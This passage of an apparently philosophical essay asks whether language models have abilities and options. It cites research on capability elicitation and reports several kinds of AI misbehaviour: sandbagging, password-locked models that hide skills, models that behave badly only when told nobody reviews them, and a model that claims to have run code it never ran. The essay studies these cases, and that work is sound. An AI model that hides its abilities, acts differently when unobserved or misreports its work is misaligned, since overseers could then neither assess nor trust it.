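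When the original network picked one action at a time, it had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing a new task. A million attempts would contain one success on average, and none 37% of the time, so reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to reward. Standard reinforcement learning failed to learn the tasks within a million attempts, but reinforcement learning on the metacontroller's choices, each of which starts a whole routine, reached a high success rate. The same happened with a simulated four-legged robot.

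These results are good evidence that training on single actions can produce extended routines. But a separately trained metacontroller selected the routines. Without it, the network repeated familiar sequences and almost never combined its routines in the new order. So although the network contains the routines, it has the ability to complete the new tasks only together with the metacontroller. Kobayashi and colleagues stress that their tasks were simple and controlled, and they leave large language models to future work.

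### Why testers retrain models

Testers often change a model's weights because failing to find a prompt that elicits a skill is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists two common kinds of elicitation: prompting, with or without a scaffold, and fine-tuning, or brief further training, on the dangerous task itself. Prompts can miss a skill for odd reasons. For example, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model might also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

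In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) asked when fine-tuning reveals such hidden skill. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give such responses. A prompt that asks for the work of a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

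"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" tests fine-tuning on models whose hidden skills are known in advance. The models were trained to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The paper then tests whether fine-tuning can recover the strong answers without the password. On the orthodox analysis, a locked model is able to do the task even before fine-tuning, because a prompt with the password works.

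In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives a model less to learn from than a worked solution. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

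Reinforcement learning was less dependable because it needs some successes to reward. It did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one, and failed completely when the locked model imitated a fixed random distribution over tokens, much like UNIFORM. Greenblatt and colleagues also worried that a lock added late in training might be unusually easy to remove, so they trained small networks on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

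Later work has mostly confirmed the value of fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques on password-locked models. In its summary, fine-tuning ranks first, worked examples in the prompt do reasonably well, and activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs, does badly. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning on correct demonstrations is still the most widely used method.

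But *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) overturns part of the conclusion about steering. It reports that an improved version matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models. Steering doesn't change the weights, so these skills could be reached without retraining. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns more generally that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do during the test.

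### With enough training, almost anything

Counting retrained weights as a model's options confuses an ability with what Maier calls a potentiality. It implies that a model can do whatever it would do after retraining, which is like saying that a newborn can speak Mandarin because she could learn it. Consider a model that multiplies reliably and an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. Training once turned a random network like this one into the reliable model, so by this standard the untrained network can multiply. It and every other model of that design can also do anything else that such a network could learn. The size of the network and the limits of training methods rule out some things, but this standard is nearly as generous as the one that counts every sequence of tokens as an option.

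Harding and Sharadin see no natural point at which fine-tuning becomes training. Fine-tuning a model is the same process as training a new one from the old weights, so they count the result as a new model. They add that if fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of computing fine-tuning takes might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

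In the password experiments, the researchers knew that every locked skill was present, yet some took one demonstration to unlock and others took hundreds. The number of demonstrations therefore doesn't show by itself whether a model already had a skill. A tester who sees a model learn something from two hundred examples also needs to know how many a model without the skill would take.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons, though for behaviours rather than skills. The researchers built five models that each behaved badly in one way, such as leaving out obvious risks, but only when told that nobody would review their answers. They made ten attempts to expose this, using tricks such as starting the model's answer for it, but couldn't distinguish these models from controls. They then fine-tuned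 both groups on open examples of the bad behaviour, updating only a random 5% of the trainable weights. For all five behaviours, the model that already had the behaviour came to show it more than its control did.

Kane and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model that sometimes reports having run code when it hasn't. For this behaviour, training 5% of the weights produced 64% of the effect of training them all. It produced no effect for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs, which a large search for prompts had never elicited from this model. Training too few weights taught the models nothing, and training too many removed the difference because the controls learned the behaviour as well. They thus measured a version of the trivial result, and avoided it by training only a small share of the weights.

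### Counting the bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more general measure of how much a model learns from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, one records how improbable it finds the correct answer. One then subtracts what the finished model would still score on the same number of new problems:

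EDL = Σ −log₂ p(i) − n × L

Here p(i) is the probability the model gives to the answer in example i just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average −log₂ p on new problems. The result is the information, in bits, that the model learned from the examples and can use on new problems.

Suppose the invented model answers with only the number both before and after retraining. The right product scores 5.64 bits before retraining, when the success rate is 2%, and 0.07 bits afterward, when it is 95%. If a single example produced the whole improvement, the model absorbed about 5.6 bits. If the score instead fell steadily over 10,000 examples, the model absorbed about 28,000 bits, even though the final success rate is the same.

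One example can help a lot when a model already has the right rule and only needs to know which one to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4" and "a simple addition problem", and one example may settle which kind the questioner wants. Teaching a model a new rule tends to take more examples because they have to cover everything the task involves. If each example showed one of the hundred single-digit products at random, a model would need about 519 examples on average to see them all.

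The measure also avoids counting memorisation or format learning as a gain in arithmetic. If the answers in the examples are random, a model may memorise them, but this doesn't help with new problems, so the expected result is zero. A model also often improves quickly at first because it is learning the required format, such as writing "The answer is" before the number. Scoring only the digits of the answer excludes this improvement.

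Experiments on real models are consistent with this. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to tasks that include arithmetic and finds that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 of a model's parameters, chosen at random, recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a hundred of them hold 1,600 bits, far too few to store a table of 81 million products.

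### Revealed or taught

The invented model scores 95% after brief retraining, but that score doesn't show whether retraining revealed an ability or taught one. With its old weights, the model could already reach about 93% by working step by step and checking digit sums. Retraining might only have made it use such methods without being told, in which case it could already do the arithmetic and gained only the habit. Or retraining might have taught it to compute products far better without writing out its working. A tester should first check whether the retrained model writes out its working.

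If it gives only the number, comparisons can help. The tester could run three brief retrainings, each with the same small number of examples and the same small share of the weights:

1. the invented model on multiplication
2. a control model with similar earlier training but no multiplication in it
3. the invented model on a made-up operation that is about as hard as multiplication and that it can't have met before

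She should take the examples from a narrow range, such as numbers below 3,000, and test on numbers above 5,000, so that success requires more than the examples contain. If only the first retraining works, it probably revealed an ability the model already had. If all three work equally well, the first probably taught the model to multiply. She should also repeat the experiment with more examples to find out how many the controls need to work equally well, since enough examples would teach the model any of the tasks. Finding a good control is the hard part, because nobody can be sure that two tasks are equally difficult for a network. Similar comparisons would help inform the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

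Even a clear result in favour of revealed skill would not prove that the original model could multiply. If a single session of therapy cured Lehrer's man of his phobia and he then took a red sweet, the speed of the cure would be good evidence that nothing had been wrong with his hand, but he would still have been unable to take one the day before. Quick retraining can likewise show that a model had most of what multiplication requires without showing whether the model could use it. The case for ability is stronger for a password-locked model, because a prompt can bring out the skill without any change to the weights.

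### Policies and the four tests

A model's whole policy passes the possibility test, because the model already follows it, but fails the selection test. A request or reward can change what the model writes, but the policy already specifies how the model responds to requests and rewards, so neither changes the policy.

Routines are better candidates for options. Suppose a model begins long multiplication when asked for an exact answer, but rounds the numbers first when asked for a rough figure. Both routines are possible with its present weights, and ordinary reasons affect which one it begins. If the model has enough information to match the routine to the request, the routine also passes the knowledge test, and the model carries it out itself. In the grid experiments, the metacontroller selected the routines, so they pass the selection test for the whole system but not for the network alone.

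Policies that would require other weights fail the possibility test, because the model receiving the question has only its current weights. They usually fail the selection test as well, since engineers decide whether to retrain. A model with the right tools might start a fine-tuning run on a copy of its own weights, and starting the run could pass all four tests, just as a tool call can. But if Harding and Sharadin are right that new weights make a new model, the original model would be training a different model to multiply rather than learning to multiply.

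## Whether a language model chooses among its options

A tool call or a routine such as long multiplication does well on the four tests for an option, but the selection test only makes sense if something selects. A stomach also responds to what arrives in it, but nobody says it has options. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model is more like a stomach or a person in this respect, and some think its abilities don't depend on the answer.

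### Abilities without an agent

Harding and Sharadin leave open whether language models are agents. Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, explains what "able" means for people and things alike without mentioning agency. Steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons, and a sick person may be able to fight off a virus, though neither is an action that anyone selects. In slightly simplified form, his definition is:

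S is able to do A if and only if S does A in some relevant possible situation, and in every such situation a state of S is causally sufficient for A.

A state is causally sufficient for A if A always follows from it, given the background circumstances. Santorio models an expert dart player with two equations:

M = I

T = min(C, M)

The variables I, M, C and T are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. I is whether she intends to throw, M is whether she makes the correct movement, C is whether the circumstances are favourable, and T is whether she hits the target. When C is 1, her intention guarantees a hit. A beginner's movement also depends on chance, so his intention does not guarantee a hit. Clem, a middling player, is able to hit the board but not its top half, because her intention is sufficient only for hitting the board.

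This captures the control that Susie lacks at the dartboard, but it is awkward to apply to a model that samples at random. If the random draws count as background circumstances, UNIFORM is able to give any product, because it can't fail to write the right digits when the draws select them. Otherwise, even the retrained invented model is unable to multiply, because its state leaves a 5% chance of error. The definition could require only a nearly sufficient state, but it would then need a threshold for "nearly".

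The definition also treats steel and the dart player alike, even though she would aim at a different part of the board if given a reason, and steel doesn't respond to reasons. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a model's answers. But a theory of agentive ability has to include it, because it is what the notion of an option adds.

### Beliefs and desires in software

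Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some software has beliefs and desires. Their main example is the language agent, a language model inside a program that stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as sentences. In 2023, Park and colleagues filled a simulated town, Smallville, with such agents. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

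Dispositionalists hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The stored sentence about the party gives the agent such a disposition. Interpretationists hold that an agent has the beliefs and desires that make its behaviour look rational. Attributing the goal of a party to the agent helps to do this, because little else would connect all those conversations.

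If this is right, Schwarz's definition of objective options, which depends on possible changes in an agent's beliefs and desires, applies to language agents almost as it stands. An experimenter could change a desire by editing a sentence in the agent's files, and then see whether the agent organises a chess club instead. But the experimenter could also insert a desire that no ordinary reason would produce, so the definition still has to limit which changes count, as in the case of the man with the phobia.

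A model without such files only writes text, which may seem too little to count as acting. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which divide a goal into smaller ones, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They find strong evidence that models represent the world. For example, classifiers could read the state of each square on an Othello board from the activations of a model trained only on lists of moves, with an error rate of 1.7%. They leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

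An agent may not need desires. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) reports the philosopher Patrick Butlin's view that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their effects over several steps. Desires require more, including a coherent set of goals that the system learned and uses in practical reasoning. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify as agents, but most get their goals from designers and so lack desires.

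Cappelen and Dever argue more boldly that models have beliefs and intentions, because we routinely say that models answer questions, and answering a question requires both. Millière and Buckner also describe this argument. Its weak point is the premise that models answer questions, since someone who doubts that models have intentions will also doubt that they answer questions in the sense that requires them.

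### Goals that change with the prompt

The main reason to doubt that a language model chooses among its options is that a small change in wording can greatly change what it does. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Ward takes this to be much the same as adapting robustly across environments to achieve coherent goals. Language models sometimes adapt to irrelevant features of a prompt instead, and he finds the evidence about their agency inconclusive.

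Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Other difficulties they mention are that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt, that each session starts from a blank slate, and that training, developers' instructions and users' instructions all influence behaviour with no clear order of priority. There are also doubts about beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe classifiers that researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The classifiers did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

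Some of these difficulties are less serious than they look. An employee whose manager sets her goals still chooses how to pursue them. Whether a model starts from a blank slate depends on its scaffold, since the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 kept a shared record for eleven days. Instability matters more, because if an irrelevant word determines whether a model starts long multiplication or guesses, the model isn't selecting either for a reason. But a tester can measure this by rewording the request and seeing whether the model still starts the same routine, much as in the input-change test for trying. To select an option, a model needs a preference that survives such changes for the length of a task, but it doesn't need a lasting character.

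Even if saying that a model has goals is only a useful description, saying that it has options can be useful in the same way. Saying that it has the option of using a calculator would then mean that we can predict when it will use one by treating it as a chooser.

### Predicting success

Choosing well requires some idea of what each option will achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones, though Claude models were a partial exception.

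In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in turn. It could decline, or accept and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. If p is the chance of success, accepting is worth on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

so it pays only when p is above one half. The experimenters chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 went on accepting too many offers and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses and by the fifth offer was accepting about half, which raised its profits, though it barely improved at telling which tasks it could solve. All the models chose fairly rationally given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high.

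Both experiments switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. In a third experiment, models worked on 499 longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found large gaps on 100 harder programming tasks. They asked for estimates both before the work started and after it ended.

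| Model | True success rate | Average estimate after the work | Ranking before the work | Ranking after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

The ranking columns give the chance that a task the model solved got a higher estimate than one it failed, so 50% is no better than guessing. Seeing the finished work didn't help, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring. But with only 100 tasks, the uncertainty is wide (the 62% could be anything from 50% to 75%). The estimates also came from a second agent running the same model, not the one that did the work. Telling that second agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

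In *Blind Spots* (2026), before taking any action, models estimated their chances of success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was off by 38 and 41 points. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) likewise found that models were comparatively unreliable at rating their own skill from a description of a task. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, which may judge their own abilities more accurately.

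An overconfident model can still choose well if it ranks its options correctly. Suppose the invented model estimates its chance of getting a product right at 80% if it works step by step and 50% if it answers at once. The true figures are 60% and 2%, but it will still choose to work step by step. Now suppose the user values a right answer at 1 and subtracts 0.4 for the long working. Working step by step is actually worth 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, against 0.02 for answering at once. By the model's own estimates, the values are 0.40 and 0.50, so it answers at once and is almost always wrong. The model has the better option and is able to take it, but its estimates wrongly rank that option second.

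### Control over activations and control over text

Other experiments test whether a model can change its own internal states on request. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters told Claude Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums, or not to think about them, while writing an unrelated sentence. The model's activations represented aquariums more strongly when it was told to think about them than when it was told not to. As the paper points out, the model may not need any awareness of its own states to do this.

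*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) adapted a method from brain research in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. A model wrote a sentence, received a score computed from its activations on that sentence, and tried to raise or lower the score over 20 turns. The researchers used 42 scores, most of which they designed to be hard to guess from the wording. They set the scale so that 98% of a reference set of sentences fell within a 100-point range, and compared each session with one in which the displayed scores were random.

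Two of the five models succeeded. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three moved theirs by no more than one point. But another model of similar competence moved the first model's scores about as far when it wrote the sentences. The successful models had probably learned from the feedback which sentences worked, and anyone who saw the scores could do the same.

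To rule out this explanation, the researchers ran another experiment that kept the sentence the same on all 30 turns, so only the model's processing of it could change. Seven of ten models showed no control. Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B showed a little, with scores differing by up to 2 points between sessions where they were asked for a higher score and those where they were asked for a lower one. All ten models were fairly small, with 9 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may have more control.

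This weak control over activations doesn't count against models having options. A person can choose to raise an arm without choosing which neurons fire, although, as Baldelli and colleagues note, people can learn to control even a single neuron with the right feedback. The first experiment is more relevant to options. With their weights unchanged, two models learned what sort of sentence served a goal and wrote more of it, which is selecting text for its consequences. The other three models failed, so this ability can't be assumed.

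### The network and the character

A chatbot usually writes as a helpful assistant, but the same network can produce the words of a pirate, a chess opponent or a small child. If something chooses, it could be the network or the character in a particular conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent. On this view, a session that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, even if the same model wrote poems the day before. This would explain why a model's goals seem to change so much from one prompt to another. They also consider the opposite, that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the characters a model plays. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the agent to be the network together with its stored memories and plans, rather than the bare network or a character alone. They compare the network to the agent's cerebral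 cortex.

The network and the character it plays can have different options. Suppose a user asks the invented model to play a child who has never learned long multiplication. If the user then asks the child to multiply two large numbers, the child can only guess. The network could write out the working, and would do so if the user told it to drop the role, so working step by step is an option for the network but not for the child. A character can also have options that the network lacks. For example, a burglar in a story can open a safe, but the network can only write that she does.

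The running session, including its character and any memory and tools, is a better candidate for the chooser than the network alone. A single pass through the network only scores the next token, whereas choosing a routine and carrying it out takes many passes, linked by the growing text. One could instead credit the network with the abilities of every character it can play. That is a sensible standard for anyone worried about stolen weights, because a thief can ask for any character, but the thief then does part of the choosing.

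This could be wrong. Suppose the model playing the child dropped the role and answered carefully as soon as the user mentioned that a patient's dose depended on the product. If it did this reliably across many roles, that would be evidence of a chooser behind the characters, with more options than any of them.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | What selects it | Does the model know what it is good for? |
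|---|---|---|
| A single token | Often a random draw | Rarely, except in very short answers |
| An exact response | Mostly random draws | Rarely |
| A kind of response or a routine | Often the model, given reasons | Often, but with too much confidence |
| A tool call | Usually the model, given reasons | Usually |
| A user's prompt | The user | The choice is not the model's |
| The model's whole policy | Training | The choice is not the model's |
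| New weights | Usually engineers | The choice is not the model's |

Kinds of response, including routines and tool calls, fit agentive ability best. For example, accepting and declining an offer of work are two kinds of response, and the models chose between them largely in line with their own estimates of success. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also began to decline more often after losing money. A thermostat responds to temperature, but it doesn't change how it responds based on the results. Sonnet's behaviour comes close to Butlin's standard for agency, at least within a session. GPT-4.1 is a weaker case because its behaviour hardly changed.

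Random sampling is a difficulty for this view. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 55%, the response depends on the random draw as much as on the model. But if a good reason raises that probability to 99%, the draw hardly matters. Selection is therefore a matter of degree, and a model that gives two responses equal probability has barely selected either.

Under Mandelkern and colleagues' definition, an option doesn't have to be the deed itself. The view can therefore account for the ability to multiply even though the invented model can select only an attempt at multiplication, not a right answer. The deed is giving the right product, and the option is working step by step and checking digit sums, which gets the model past the 90% threshold. Whether the model can multiply then depends on whether a request for accuracy would lead it to run the check.

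Some abilities don't fit the view at all. Recognising that a sentence is in French is more like smelling than like serving a tennis ball, and a model may do it without selecting anything. The same may be true of the invented model's 2% on plain questions, if it computes the product in a single pass through its weights without choosing a method. Jaster's wider account fits these cases better because it requires only a trigger.

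### Who decides how finely to describe an option

A critic could object that options of this sort depend on how the evaluator sorts responses. One tester might sort them into attempts and refusals and another into long and short ones, so the model seems to gain options with every new scheme. Harding and Sharadin similarly accept that, before testing an ability, someone has to decide which problems belong to the task and what counts as solving them, and that the best decision often depends on how people will use the model. For some purposes, "about 33.8 million" is a good enough answer to 4,638 × 7,291.

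But describing a set of outcomes doesn't give anyone control over which one occurs. Clem can't place a dart in the top half of the board, however clearly someone marks the line. Suppose a tester asks a model for responses of exactly 60 words and gets them 5% of the time, then asks for 50 to 70 words and gets them 95% of the time. The tester chose to describe responses by length, but how precisely the model can control length depends on the model. Another tester who sorts responses by tone will find different limits, and the two results don't conflict.

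Part of the objection still holds. The tester has to decide how often the model must comply and which reasons to offer it. She can also miss an option because she has no description for it, as with Schwarz's marksman, who controls his aim more finely than he can describe. Baldelli and colleagues' first experiment suggests how to look for such options. They gave the models a score to raise or lower, without asking for any particular kind of sentence, and two of the models found sentences that changed it.
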